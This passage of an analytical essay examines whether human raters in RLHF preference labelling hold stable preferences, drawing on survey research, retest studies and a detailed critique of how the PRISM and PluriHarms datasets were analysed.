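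An arbitrary number can also shift the scores people give, a problem that comparisons avoid. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) asked 55 students whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students whose numbers fell in the top fifth offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth about $16. Yet nearly all the students valued the products sensibly relative to one another, offering more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball.

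A rater may do the same with a 100-point scale. If she gives the first answer an arbitrary 70, she can still place later answers sensibly above or below it, and her scores will look orderly. But her 70 can't be compared with another rater's. The developer can reduce this problem by using only the order of each rater's scores, or by subtracting each rater's average from her scores, but neither will help much if her standard drifts during the session. Orderly scores are also weaker evidence that a rater holds a preference than they appear, since the students' prices were orderly too.

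Comparisons also have drawbacks. Without a strength scale, they don't record how much better the chosen answer is, and a rater who finds both answers terrible can't say so. The choice between comparisons and scores also affects which model appears best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on comparisons and another on scores, using labels from GPT-3.5, and had each pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the results with a reference model's answers, the comparison-trained version won 45.1% of the time and the score-trained version 39.2%. When people scored the results instead, the score-trained version came out very slightly ahead.

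### Wording the question

In 1940, the pollster Donald Rugg asked some Americans whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should forbid them. He reported in 1941 that 62% of the first group said it should not allow them, but only 46% of the second said it should forbid them. Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz proposed in 1986 that indifferent people cause much of the difference. These people consider whether they want what the question names, and because they want neither the speeches nor a ban, they would say no to either question.

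The same could easily happen on a labelling form. A rater with no view on whether a chatbot should discuss a certain drug may say no to "Should the assistant answer this?" and also to "Should the assistant refuse?" A better question includes both courses of action. The developer can also give each wording to a random half of the raters, which requires no extra labels and shows how much the result depends on the wording.

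Raters also fill gaps in the question with their own assumptions, including some about the system they are training. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better only if the car never slips. A rater who wants the car to arrive quickly and safely therefore needs some belief about how well it drives to decide which route to reward.

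To test this, they showed people 15 pairs of simulated drives, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious drives more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed detectably from the people who had seen no video. Attention checks removed many participants, leaving only 46 per group, and the analysis included only answers in which participants were extremely confident. The evidence is therefore modest, but the mechanism is plausible. A rater who believes a chatbot often invents facts might reward a vague answer that she would mark down if it came from a reliable expert.

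This kind of instability can occur even when raters have preferences, since both groups could have cared equally about speed and safety. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about the system's known limitations, or showing them its current behaviour at intervals. But the developer has to describe those limitations accurately, because a misleading description would shift the labels as the videos did.

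### Which answer comes first

A satisficer who finds the first answer acceptable may barely read the second. Suppose that in the earlier community, where 30 people prefer A, 10 prefer B and 60 have no view, those 60 always pick the answer on the left. A then wins 90 to 10 when it is on the left but loses 30 to 70 when it is on the right.

Most developers therefore randomise the order. This stops position from deciding the winner, but the 60 empty labels stay in the data as noise.

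Even if raters choose the answer in one position more often, the position may not be the reason. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students preferred the first answer 43% of the time and the second 37%. But the students had also scored the answers shown first somewhat higher when judging them one at a time, so those answers were probably better.

A stricter method is to show each pair in both orders. Bansal and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 and recorded a tie whenever its choice changed with the order, which made 47.1% of its comparisons ties. With people, the method doubles the cost of labeling, and a rater who remembers the pair may repeat her first choice to seem consistent. It may make more sense to use the method on a small sample rather than the whole dataset, to learn how many labels depend on position. That number matters for training because a reward model can learn from surface features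 that sway undecided raters.

### One overall judgement or several

Dsouza and Kovatchev left "quality" undefined to allow for personal interpretations. A rater asked for an overall judgement has to decide how much accuracy, warmth and brevity each matter. If she has no settled weights, she will probably give most weight to whatever stands out in the pair of answers, such as accuracy if one has a glaring error or brevity if one is unusually long.

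Asking raters about each criterion separately brings the same considerations to mind every time. It also shows whether two raters disagree about the facts or about what matters. OpenAI's InstructGPT raters, for instance, gave each answer an overall score and answered yes-or-no questions about it, including whether it was toxic.

However, more questions mean more work, and a tired rater may give the same score to every criterion. Her general impression may also affect each judgement, so that a friendly answer seems more accurate than it is. Someone also has to combine the criteria. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* uses a strict order for questions that the supplied documents can answer. It compares responses first on whether they attempt an answer, then on whether the documents support that answer, then on correctness, and finally on completeness. The first difference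 decides the winner, so completeness cannot make up for an unsupported claim.

Such a rule is clear, and it suits labels meant to apply a developer's policy. It suits a survey of the public much less well, because the developer may want to learn how much accuracy people would give up for kindness, and a fixed order settles that in advance. Asking an overall question, and then asking about a few criteria on a random subset of items, would preserve the public's own trade-off and give some idea of the reasons for it.

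### How long raters have

Bansal and colleagues paid their workers $18 an hour and spent about $1,000 on 6,000 labels, which works out at roughly half a minute per label. That may be enough time to judge a list of beach activities, but it is hardly enough to decide whether an account of a political dispute is fair.

Raters with too little time rely on whatever they can notice quickly. In a 2008 study of web surveys, Neil Malhotra found that among less educated respondents, those who finished fastest were the most likely to favour options near the top of a list. They may have both hurried and chosen carelessly because they didn't care about the survey, in which case a timer that prevents early submission would slow such people down without making them think. Paying by the hour rather than by the label at least removes a reason to rush.

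Giving raters more time can change their preferences as well as uncover them. In 1991, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to rate five strawberry jams. The ratings of students who just tasted the jams correlated at 0.55 with those of trained experts. Among students who first wrote down their reasons for liking or disliking each jam, the correlation was only 0.11. These students probably came up with reasons that were easy to put into words, then adjusted their ratings to fit. Requiring a written justification for every label may make raters read more carefully, but on matters of taste it could also lead them to form preferences that fit their justifications.

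## Asking the same rater again to see whether an answer is stable

One round of labels can't show whether a rater would give the same answer next week. Researchers could test this by asking her again, but they seldom do. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched the more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-technology research and found only 56 that reported how often raters agreed with themselves. More than half of those were about machine translation.

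### Three kinds of agreement

Test–retest agreement is how often the same rater gives the same answer to the same item on two occasions. Researchers report it less often than they report how well raters agree with each other, or whether a second batch of labels would give the same average.

An advertising dataset shows how easily a reader could confuse them. For *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked raters to compare, two at a time, versions of a chatbot's answer with an advertisement placed before it, early in it, late in it or after it. The researchers then split their 258 conversations into random halves, scored the four positions in each half with an extended Bradley–Terry formula, and checked how closely the two sets of scores matched. For overall preference, this split-half reliability was 0.975 when the advertisement carried a "sponsored" label and 0.966 when it didn't,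 where 1 is a perfect match.

These numbers suggest that a new set of conversations would produce much the same ranking of the positions, which is all that Ai and colleagues claim. The numbers don't show that individual raters had views. Suppose one rater in five dislikes advertisements at the front and the other four choose at random. The front position will lose by about 60 to 40 in each half of the data. With enough comparisons, the two halves will match almost perfectly, even though four out of five raters chose at random.

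Split-half reliability can also be low when everyone has a firm view. If each rater had a favourite position and the favourites were evenly spread across the four positions, all four would score about the same. The small differences between them would be mostly due to chance, so the halves might hardly match.

Low agreement between raters is just as ambiguous. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people scored the similarity of two chatbot answers on a five-point scale. Their overall scores agreed weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.373, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But when the same person scored a pair again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order, the two scores never differed by more than one point. Two scores picked at random would be that close 52% of the time, but the fact that it happened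 every time suggests that these people were applying different standards consistently.

Test–retest agreement can be high even when a rater has no view. A rater who always picks the longer answer will make the same choices both times. So will one who always picks the answer on the left, unless the developer swaps the answers' positions the second time.

### Why people change their answers

Political scientists have argued for sixty years about what it means when people answer the same question differently at different times. The University of Michigan's Survey Research Center asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) reported that on a typical question only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, where chance alone would give 10. The interviewers had already invited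 people without an opinion to say so.

Converse found that people's answers from 1956 resembled their answers from 1958 and 1960 about equally. If their opinions had drifted, the 1956 answers should have been closer to those from 1958. He proposed that the public contains two groups, one with fixed opinions and one that answers as if tossing a coin each time. This model fitted the answers almost exactly on one question, about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, and less well on the others. If the model held for a typical question with two evenly matched sides, 13 in 20 people taking the same side both times would mean that 30% had fixed views and 70% had none.

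Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, replied that the same answers are compatible with nearly everyone having a stable opinion. In his model, each person has a true position, but vague questions and answer options make her answer differ from it by a random amount each time.

The sociologist David Heise published a standard correction for measurement error in 1969. Suppose the correlation between any two of the three interviews is 0.4. Heise estimates the question's reliability by multiplying the correlation between the first and second interviews by the correlation between the second and third, then dividing by the correlation between the first and third, which gives 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.4 = 0.4. Dividing an observed correlation by this reliability gives the correlation between people's true positions, which is 0.4 / 0.4 = 1. On this account, nobody's opinion moved,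 and the changes in their answers were all error. The same equal correlations had persuaded Converse that many people had no opinion. Achen made somewhat different assumptions from Heise, but he too attributed nearly all the inconsistency in Converse's panel to vague questions.

The correction can't show where the error comes from, because it treats a random answer and a misunderstood question alike. Achen blamed the questions partly because well-informed people were nearly as inconsistent as everyone else. Some later evidence supports him. Alwin and Krosnick (1991), in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, estimated the reliability of 96 attitude measures from surveys that interviewed people three times, and found that it varied with features of the question. For example, questions with more answer options tended to be more reliable.

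Zaller and Feldman (1992) proposed that most people have conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind. They rejected Converse and Achen's shared assumption that a person has either one opinion on an issue or none. Someone asked whether the government should spend more on services may think of her local school in one interview and her tax bill in the next. Her answers differ even though she understands the question and sincerely holds both concerns. These are constructed preferences, and asking a clearer question won't necessarily make them stable.

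Later evidence is mixed. In *The Strength of Issues* (2008), Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder averaged each person's answers to many questions on the same broad subject. The averages were far more stable than the single answers, as Achen would predict, because random errors cancel out. But answers given at random by people with no view on a question would cancel out too. A person can have a lasting preference for lower public spending without having a view on any particular programme.

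Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) reached a conclusion closer to Converse's. They found that people held stable views mainly when they knew which positions go together politically and agreed with their own party. They estimated that, on many issues, only about 20–40% of Americans had stable views. It is hard to see why this knowledge would matter so much if vague questions caused most of the instability. But the people with stable views may have been repeating their party's position, so their stable answers are not clear evidence that they had reached those views themselves.

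Researchers still disagree about why people change their survey answers. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability?*, a recent paper on the Harvard political scientist Gary King's website, presents the dispute as a choice between blaming citizens for lacking preferences and blaming researchers for flawed surveys, and notes that the same question arises in research on religion, immigration and health. According to PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23% flip rate*, Harvard researchers have tested both explanations and found them inadequate. They also found a rate close to that 23% in a 1948 study of voters in Elmira, New York. When people in that study were asked about their vote again a month later, the share who changed their answer fell in a range with a midpoint of 22%.

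### How many times to ask

Suppose raters compare two answers, A and B, and half choose each. When the developer asks again, 75% of the raters repeat their choice.

Converse's model fits a repeat rate of 75% if half the raters have fixed views and always repeat themselves, while the other half toss a coin and repeat themselves half the time. But the same rate could also arise if nobody is guessing and each rater leans towards one answer, which she picks with probability p. She repeats herself if she picks her favourite twice or the other answer twice, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals 75% when p is about 85.4%. Raters like this would fit either Achen's account, in which a rater sometimes answers against her true position because the question is vague, or Zaller and Feldman's, in which a different consideration sometimes comes to mind.

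Asking a third time doesn't distinguish the two cases. In both, 62.5% of raters give the same answer all three times. Because the item is evenly split, every other sequence of three answers is also as common in one case as in the other, so hiring more raters won't help.

A third round can reveal gradual change, though. In both cases the first and third answers match 75% of the time, as often as the first and second. If instead raters always reported their current view and a random quarter of them changed sides between each round and the next, the first and third answers would match only 62.5% of the time. Converse made this comparison using answers from 1956, 1958 and 1960.

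With four rounds, the two cases finally come apart:

| Answers over four rounds | Half have fixed views, half toss a coin | Everyone picks a favourite 85.4% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 56.25% | 53.1% |
| Three of one, one of the other | 25% | 37.5% |
| Two of each | 18.75% | 9.4% |

Raters who choose at random often give each answer twice, while raters with a strong leaning rarely do. Among 100 raters, the developer would expect about 19 such splits in the first case and 9 in the second, which is usually enough to tell the cases apart. With ten raters and a single item, the developer would expect about two and one, which is too small a difference to be useful.

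Real raters are probably a mixture of the two, and four rounds give only a rough idea of the proportions. Which case is closer to the truth still matters. In the first, half the raters have nothing to tell the developer about this item. In the second, every rater has a preference, and treating the less consistent ones as guessers would lose information.

### Retests of people comparing and labelling text

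*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a retest that closely resembles ordinary preference labelling. Participants supplied questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, then compared two new answers to each, only one of which drew on stored information about the participant. Ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

When asked again, raters preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They chose it again in 34 of 46 comparisons (73.9%) if they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) if they had called it "slightly better". The researchers thought the weaker preferences were too inconsistent to use when testing their models.

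With so few comparisons, a difference of 15 percentage points could well be chance. Raters could also answer "about the same", and moving from a slight preference to none counted as inconsistent, so 58.6% is not directly comparable with the 50% expected from a coin. Even so, 68% is not high for people judging answers to their own questions, where they seem most likely to have preferences. Scores may be even less stable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in the PRISM dataset, the typical rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts she rated.

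Abercrombie and colleagues also retested raters after two weeks. Sixteen American crowdworkers judged whether texts were offensive, whether their sentiment was positive or negative, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether particular expressions referred to anything. They gave an item the same label as before 74.2% of the time, while two different raters agreed on a label 66.7% of the time.

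A rater contradicted herself on about 26% of items and contradicted someone else on about 33%. Raters therefore disagreed with themselves roughly three-quarters as often as they disagreed with each other, which leaves less room for lasting differences of opinion than the 33% alone suggests. But Abercrombie and colleagues had chosen items on which earlier raters disagreed, so raters would probably be more consistent on ordinary ones. Almost half of the 30 raters also dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually conscientious.

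Raters agreed with their own earlier labels 74.4% of the time when judging offensiveness and 72.6% of the time when judging whether one sentence followed from another, even though the first seems a matter of opinion and the second seems more like a matter of logic. However, the two tasks with the highest self-agreement offered only two labels, while the others offered three. Raters are more likely to repeat a label by chance when there are fewer to choose from, so these percentages are a poor guide to which subjects people have firmer views about.

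The researchers had hoped to diagnose items by combining agreement between raters with each rater's agreement with their own earlier labels. If raters disagree with each other but stick to their own labels, the item probably divides opinion. If they also contradict themselves, the item may be ambiguous or difficult, or the raters may be careless. The idea is sensible, but when two experts sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, their categories had no detectable relationship to the agreement figures. The experts also barely agreed with each other on some tasks, so their sorting may be as much at fault as the idea.

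The interval between rounds also affects the result. Most of the 56 papers either repeated items within a single session or didn't give enough detail to tell. A rater in the same session may remember her first label and copy it. In one of the two papers that compared intervals, consistency fell as the gap grew from a few minutes to a few days. In the other, it kept falling between one week and a month. A long interval avoids the memory problem but gives people more time to change their minds, which is another reason to ask more than twice.

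### Retests of moral choices

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people up to ten times over two weeks which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, described by details such as the years of life each would gain and how many people depended on them. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the patients and details to make these pairs harder to recognise. They analysed responses from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, which used more complicated cases.

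Participants made their usual choice at least 99% of the time on pairs that nearly everyone decided the same way, but 86–88% of the time on the three controversial pairs in the second study. According to the paper's abstract, participants changed their answers to controversial cases 10–18% of the time, but its results for individual pairs range from about 5% to 14% across the two studies.

These people look much more consistent than the raters in the other retests, partly because Boerstler and colleagues use a measure that gives higher scores. They count how often each person made her most common choice. Someone who picks one patient eight times out of ten scores 80%, but two of her ten answers taken at random match only 64% of the time. The measure also can't fall below 50%, and someone who answered twenty times by tossing a coin would score 59% on average. The results for the controversial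 pairs convert to a repeat agreement of roughly 80%, which is still higher than in the other retests, but by a smaller margin.

Inattention doesn't seem to be the main cause. Participants took longer when they went against their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds rather than 9.1 on one controversial pair. They were also least stable when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients about equally. This looks more like weak preference than random choice, though someone with no view might hesitate too. Participants in the second study answered each repeated pair up to twenty times, so their answers could help test the two explanations, as in the four-round example.

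Boerstler and colleagues also looked for changes in how people made their decisions. They fitted a statistical model to each participant's choices in each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, simple models of the same person from different sessions agreed 82.7% of the time, and models of two different people agreed 77.7% of the time. This doesn't show that people's principles changed from day to day, because even models of simulated participants who applied one rule without error agreed only 89.3% of the time. More than half of the apparent change could therefore come from fitting a model to just 60 choices.

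In a larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked similar questions in up to five sessions. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, these 404 departed from their usual choice 6–20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. As in the earlier study, the way stability is measured makes answers look more stable than they are.

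Keswani and colleagues wanted to distinguish people who had changed their minds from people whose answers were noisy. Models of the same person agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was only −0.12, so gradual change explains little of the instability. Many of the people with the steadiest answers came to rely more heavily on the factor they cared about most. A developer should prefer their later answers if they were working out what they thought, but their earlier answers if they were getting tired and taking a shortcut. Choices alone can't show which happened, and the researchers conclude that developers will have to ask people for their reasons as well.

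### Showing people a choice they did not make

Asking for reasons has its own problem, because people can miss that their choice has been switched and then explain the one they didn't make. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues called this choice blindness. In 2005, they showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Many explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down, and some mentioned features that only that face had, such as earrings.

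It also happens with moral opinions. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people a paper survey about moral questions and, after they had answered, secretly reversed the wording of two statements, so that someone who had agreed with a statement now appeared to have agreed with its opposite. When the researchers discussed the answers with them, 69% of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the position they had just rejected.

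A developer could try this on a labelling form by occasionally presenting the rejected answer as the rater's choice and asking what made it better. If she accepts the swap, her preference was probably not very strong, though she may also have trusted the form over her memory or not wanted to object. Two similar faces are a close call, so we learn less from a missed swap between them than from one between a correct answer and a wrong one. Because the test deceives raters, the developer should tell them about it afterwards and keep the false choices out of the training data.

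Swapping people's choices to test their preferences can also change those preferences. Johansson and colleagues reported in 2014 that people who had accepted a swapped photograph as their own choice were more likely to choose that face when they saw the pair again. A developer who uses both a swap test and a retest should therefore finish the retest first, and should not show raters their earlier labels during it.

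Asking raters to confirm their choices is more honest but catches few unstable answers. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, a window showed participants which patient they were about to give the kidney to and let them go back. They went back in fewer than 2% of trials, even on the controversial pairs, where they went against their usual choice 12–14% of the time. Most of these reversals were evidently not misclicks, because participants saw what they had chosen and confirmed it.

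## Telling a missing preference from a hasty, misread or newly formed one

A rater who gives a different answer when asked again may never have had a view. She may also have hurried, misread the question, or thought of something new. The most detailed attempt to tell these causes apart in AI training data is a position paper by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (also titled *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*). They propose a test for each kind of answer and apply their scheme to two public datasets. The scheme is useful, but several of their numbers don't support it as well as they claim.

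### A test for each kind of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues write a rater's preference between two answers as 0 or 1, depending on which answer she prefers, or as ∅ if she has no preference. The developer sees only r(x, c), her response to item x under conditions c, which include the wording, the order of the answers and the time. Because a single response can't show whether she had a preference, they recommend asking again with one condition changed.

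To find non-attitudes, the developer asks the same question again later and measures test–retest agreement. When raters choose between two answers, agreement near 50% suggests guessing. To find constructed preferences, the developer rewords the question without changing its meaning, for example from "Is this response helpful?" to "Does this response assist the user effectively?" Reversing the order of the answers catches raters who settle for whichever comes first. Illogical scores, such as a high score for a reply that merely repeats the prompt, point to a measurement artifact. On a 100-point scale, the researchers usually treat two scores as matching if they are within 15 points. An answer that passes all these tests counts as a genuine preference.

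The tests don't match the categories neatly. Ghafouri and colleagues accept in their advice to developers that repeating items can't alone separate constructed preferences from non-attitudes.

For routine labelling, they suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15–20 repeats per rater. In their example, this adds about $250 to a $5,000 budget. That is enough to catch someone who guesses at everything, but it gives only a rough estimate of a rater's consistency. A rater who gives the same answer 75% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 55% to 95% on 20 repeats. The developer also learns little about whether she guesses on one particular topic, which is often what the developer needs to know.

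### Reading "helpful" differently

Suppose a user has just lost his job, and raters choose the more helpful of two replies, one that lists his legal rights and one that comforts him. One rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and picks the list. She picks it again next month, and again when the developer swaps the order or asks which reply assists the user effectively. She passes every test because the tests only compare her answers with each other, and she interprets the question the same way each time. She has a real preference for the more informative reply, but a developer who meant "helpful" to include emotional support would misinterpret it.

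Specialists in psychological testing say that such a question lacks measurement invariance. A question is measurement invariant if people with the same underlying view are equally likely to give each answer, whichever group they belong to. To check this, a developer can match raters from different groups on their underlying view and see whether they still answer the question differently, which is called differential item functioning.

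For example, two groups might agree about how informative and how warm each reply is when the developer asks about these separately, yet disagree about which reply is more helpful. They evidently see the replies the same way, but they could understand "helpful" differently, or they could have different values and disagree about how much information and warmth matter. The statistics can't show which, so the developer has to ask some raters how they understood the question. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10–20 raters as part of their most thorough level of testing, which they expect to add at least 50% to the cost of labelling.

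A longer definition may not solve the problem, because raters have to interpret the definition too. If the instructions define a helpful reply as one that "assists the user", raters still have to decide whether comforting the user counts.

Ghafouri and colleagues classify both this kind of misunderstanding and careless reading as measurement artifacts. It would be clearer to separate them, because a careless reader often contradicts herself and her label is of little use. The rater who prefers information is consistent, so her label is useful once the developer knows which question she answered.

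### Forty-four contradictory pairs of scores

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people to talk with 21 language models and rate the models' answers. Participants wrote their own prompts and moved a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they could not see. They had no guidelines about what made an answer good. The dataset contains 68,371 scored answers.

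Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases in which one rater had scored the same model's identical answer to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart. They found 44 such pairs of scores, with an average gap of 35 points. They coded each case by its type of content, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether reasonable criteria conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it. They then used these codes to judge which kind of answer it was:

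| Content | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artifact | Genuine but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Subjective | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Value-laden | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Task-based | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 44 | 25 (57%) | 14 (32%) | 4 (9%) | 1 (2%) |

One rater scored the "Hello" exchange 10, 50 and 100, which counts as a non-attitude. Another rater's scores of 89 and 15 for an accurate explanation of whether people may bury a geocache (a container hidden for a treasure hunt) also count as one. In a conversation about slavery, a chatbot agreed that it would be best to change the topic, and one rater scored this reply 90 and 59. The researchers called these scores a constructed preference, because the reply could seem either tactful or evasive.

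All 25 non-attitudes involved greetings or factual items, and none of the 18 subjective, value-laden or task-based cases was classed as a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that their categories capture real distinctions. But their method partly produced this pattern, because they called a case a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a plausible preference that would explain it. The scores hardly distinguish the categories, with an average gap of 36.5 points for non-attitudes and 33.1 for constructed preferences. All 44 cases also failed the same test, a repeat of the same item, and under the researchers' own procedure that failure points to a non-attitude.

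Their approach would probably misclassify the original example of non-attitudes. People can have views on Converse's question about electric power and housing, so coders following these rules would classify the near-random answers to it as constructed preferences. The rules make it very hard to find non-attitudes on moral or political questions, where developers have most reason to worry about them. The 25 cases do show that some people's scores for stock replies are close to meaningless.

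These percentages also don't measure how common each kind of label is. The researchers examined only scores that were at least 15 points apart, so 57% is the share of non-attitudes among contradictions. A rater who gives every greeting 50 may have no view either, but this analysis would exclude her. Only one case counted as genuine because the researchers had left out consistent scores, where most held preferences should be. Requiring an identical answer probably also made greetings overrepresented, since a model is much more likely to repeat a greeting than an essay.

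Some of the contradictions may also have simpler explanations. PRISM took participants 70 minutes on average, so many repeated scores were probably only minutes apart. After the first turn of a conversation, participants saw two answers from the same model together, so if the model wrote the same short reply twice, they scored both copies on one screen. Of the nine PRISM cases the researchers print as examples, four include a score of exactly 50, the middle of the slider. If the slider started there, some of these scores could come from raters who never moved it.

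### How often PRISM raters contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues report two very different figures for how often the same rater gave similar prompts scores at least 15 points apart. In their main table, this happened in 136 of 683 pairs, or 19.9%. In an appendix, it happened in 54.9% of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold. They note that this second pool is wider but don't explain where the extra pairs come from.

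PRISM's design offers a likely explanation. When a participant began a conversation, up to four models answered her prompt, and she scored every answer. Four answers make six pairs, all with the same prompt. PRISM has 8,011 conversations, so the opening turns should yield roughly 42,000 pairs, even after allowing for models that failed to respond. If the larger pool consists mostly of these pairs, the 54.9% doesn't measure inconsistency, because a rater who gave one model's answer 80 and another's 40 was scoring different answers to the same prompt, as Kirk and colleagues had asked.

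The rate in the larger pool also stays between 54% and 55% whether the researchers require loosely similar prompts or identical ones. They present this as a sign that the result is robust. But raters should contradict themselves less often as the prompts become more alike. We would expect a flat rate if most of the pairs were different answers to a single prompt.

The same problem seems to affect the claim that the typical PRISM rater scored more than half of her similar pairs at least 15 points apart. In an earlier version of the table, based on the smaller pool, only 26.6% of raters had any such pair. The typical rater in that pool therefore had none, so the claim must be based on the larger pool. The claim is not good evidence that most raters contradict themselves.

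Even 19.9% is too high an estimate of how often raters contradicted themselves. Of the 136 pairs with large gaps, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical answers. Where the answers differed, the rater may simply have liked one better. The researchers don't report how many of the 683 pairs had identical answers, so we can't work out how often raters contradicted themselves when they rated the same answer twice.

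### The same request in two wordings

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) collected the second dataset, *PluriHarms*, by asking 100 people in the United States to score how harmful 150 prompts were. The scale ran from 0, illustrated by a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, illustrated by a question about trafficking children. Every rater scored every prompt and was told to rely on their own values.

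No prompt appeared twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of prompts with similar meanings and found seven. One researcher judged that three pairs were the same request in different words and that the other four differed in ways that should affect the score.

On the three pairs that the researcher judged equivalent, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. In the most extreme case, one rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two prompts about a nuclear reactor. The first asked how to override its boron controls and raise reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the second asked for a plan to maximise power by changing boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that she responded to the wording, and they treat large gaps like this as signs of constructed preferences.

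The three pairs are probably not all equivalent. Both prompts in one pair ask how to reverse-engineer an app, but only one specifies finding weaknesses "without exploiting them". The researcher ignored that difference, but treated a similar assurance in a question about self-injury as a good reason for a lower score. Li and colleagues' method is another reason to doubt that similar prompts are equivalent. They had a language model write eleven versions of each starting prompt, each at a different intended level of harm, and then selected at most two of those versions. If both prompts in a pair came from the same starting prompt, one was intended to be more harmful than the other.

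Raters scored the first reactor prompt 79.6 on average and the second 64.7, so many of them evidently noticed something that made the first seem worse. For the app prompts the averages were almost equal, 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22.2% of raters gave the two prompts scores more than 30 points apart. Some raters must have scored the first higher and others the second, which looks more like instability than a shared reaction to the wording.

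People change their scores even when the wording stays the same, as the PRISM cases show, so a gap on an equivalent pair doesn't have to come from the wording, contrary to what Ghafouri and colleagues argue. Measuring the effect of wording requires knowing how often these raters would give scores 30 points apart to the same prompt, and PluriHarms has no repeated prompts. The researchers also ran a survey in which about 13% of participants shifted by at least 15 points, but that was only two of 15 people.

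The paper's broader figure for PluriHarms is that 35.7% of scores on similar prompts were inconsistent. This is misleading because it counts all 240 cases with a gap of at least 15 points, including those on the four pairs that were supposed to receive different scores. In about 106 of the 240, the rater gave the higher score to the prompt that the researcher also considered more harmful.

The clearest mistakes are on those four pairs. Raters scored the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a prompt about children tormenting a stray cat and 6 to a more graphic version. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that such raters had no real view, though they acknowledge that some may have been confused about the scale. A rater who gives animal cruelty a 6 seems at least as likely to have made a slip as to have no view.

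### Whether inconsistent raters are more lenient

The researchers also calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater, to see whether unstable judgements affect the overall results. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. For each theme with at least five prompts, they divided the variance of a rater's scores within the theme by the variance expected in a random selection of the same number of her scores. They interpret a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences, and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or missing ones.

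Raters with below-median ratios scored prompts 13.2 points higher for harm, on average, than those with above-median ratios. The correlation between the ratio and the average score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the combined judgement more permissive, rather than averaging out like random noise.

But the ratio compares a rater's scores for different prompts on one theme, not her repeated answers to the same prompt, and Li and colleagues chose prompts that range from harmless to dangerous. Suppose two raters each have a variance of 900 across all prompts. On five prompts about self-harm, one scores 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, distinguishing a question about helping a friend from a request for methods. Her variance on the theme is 1,000, so her ratio is 1.1. The other scores 85, 90, 90, 90 and 95, so her variance is 12.5 and her ratio is about 0.01. The ratio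 makes the first rater look unstable because she distinguishes between the prompts, and the second look reliable because she treats them all as dangerous.

This could also explain the 13-point difference. A rater who scores almost everything about self-harm near 100 will have a high average and little variance within that theme. The correlation may therefore show only that strict raters draw fewer distinctions near the top of the scale. The evidence would be more convincing if raters who contradicted themselves on repeated prompts were also more lenient.

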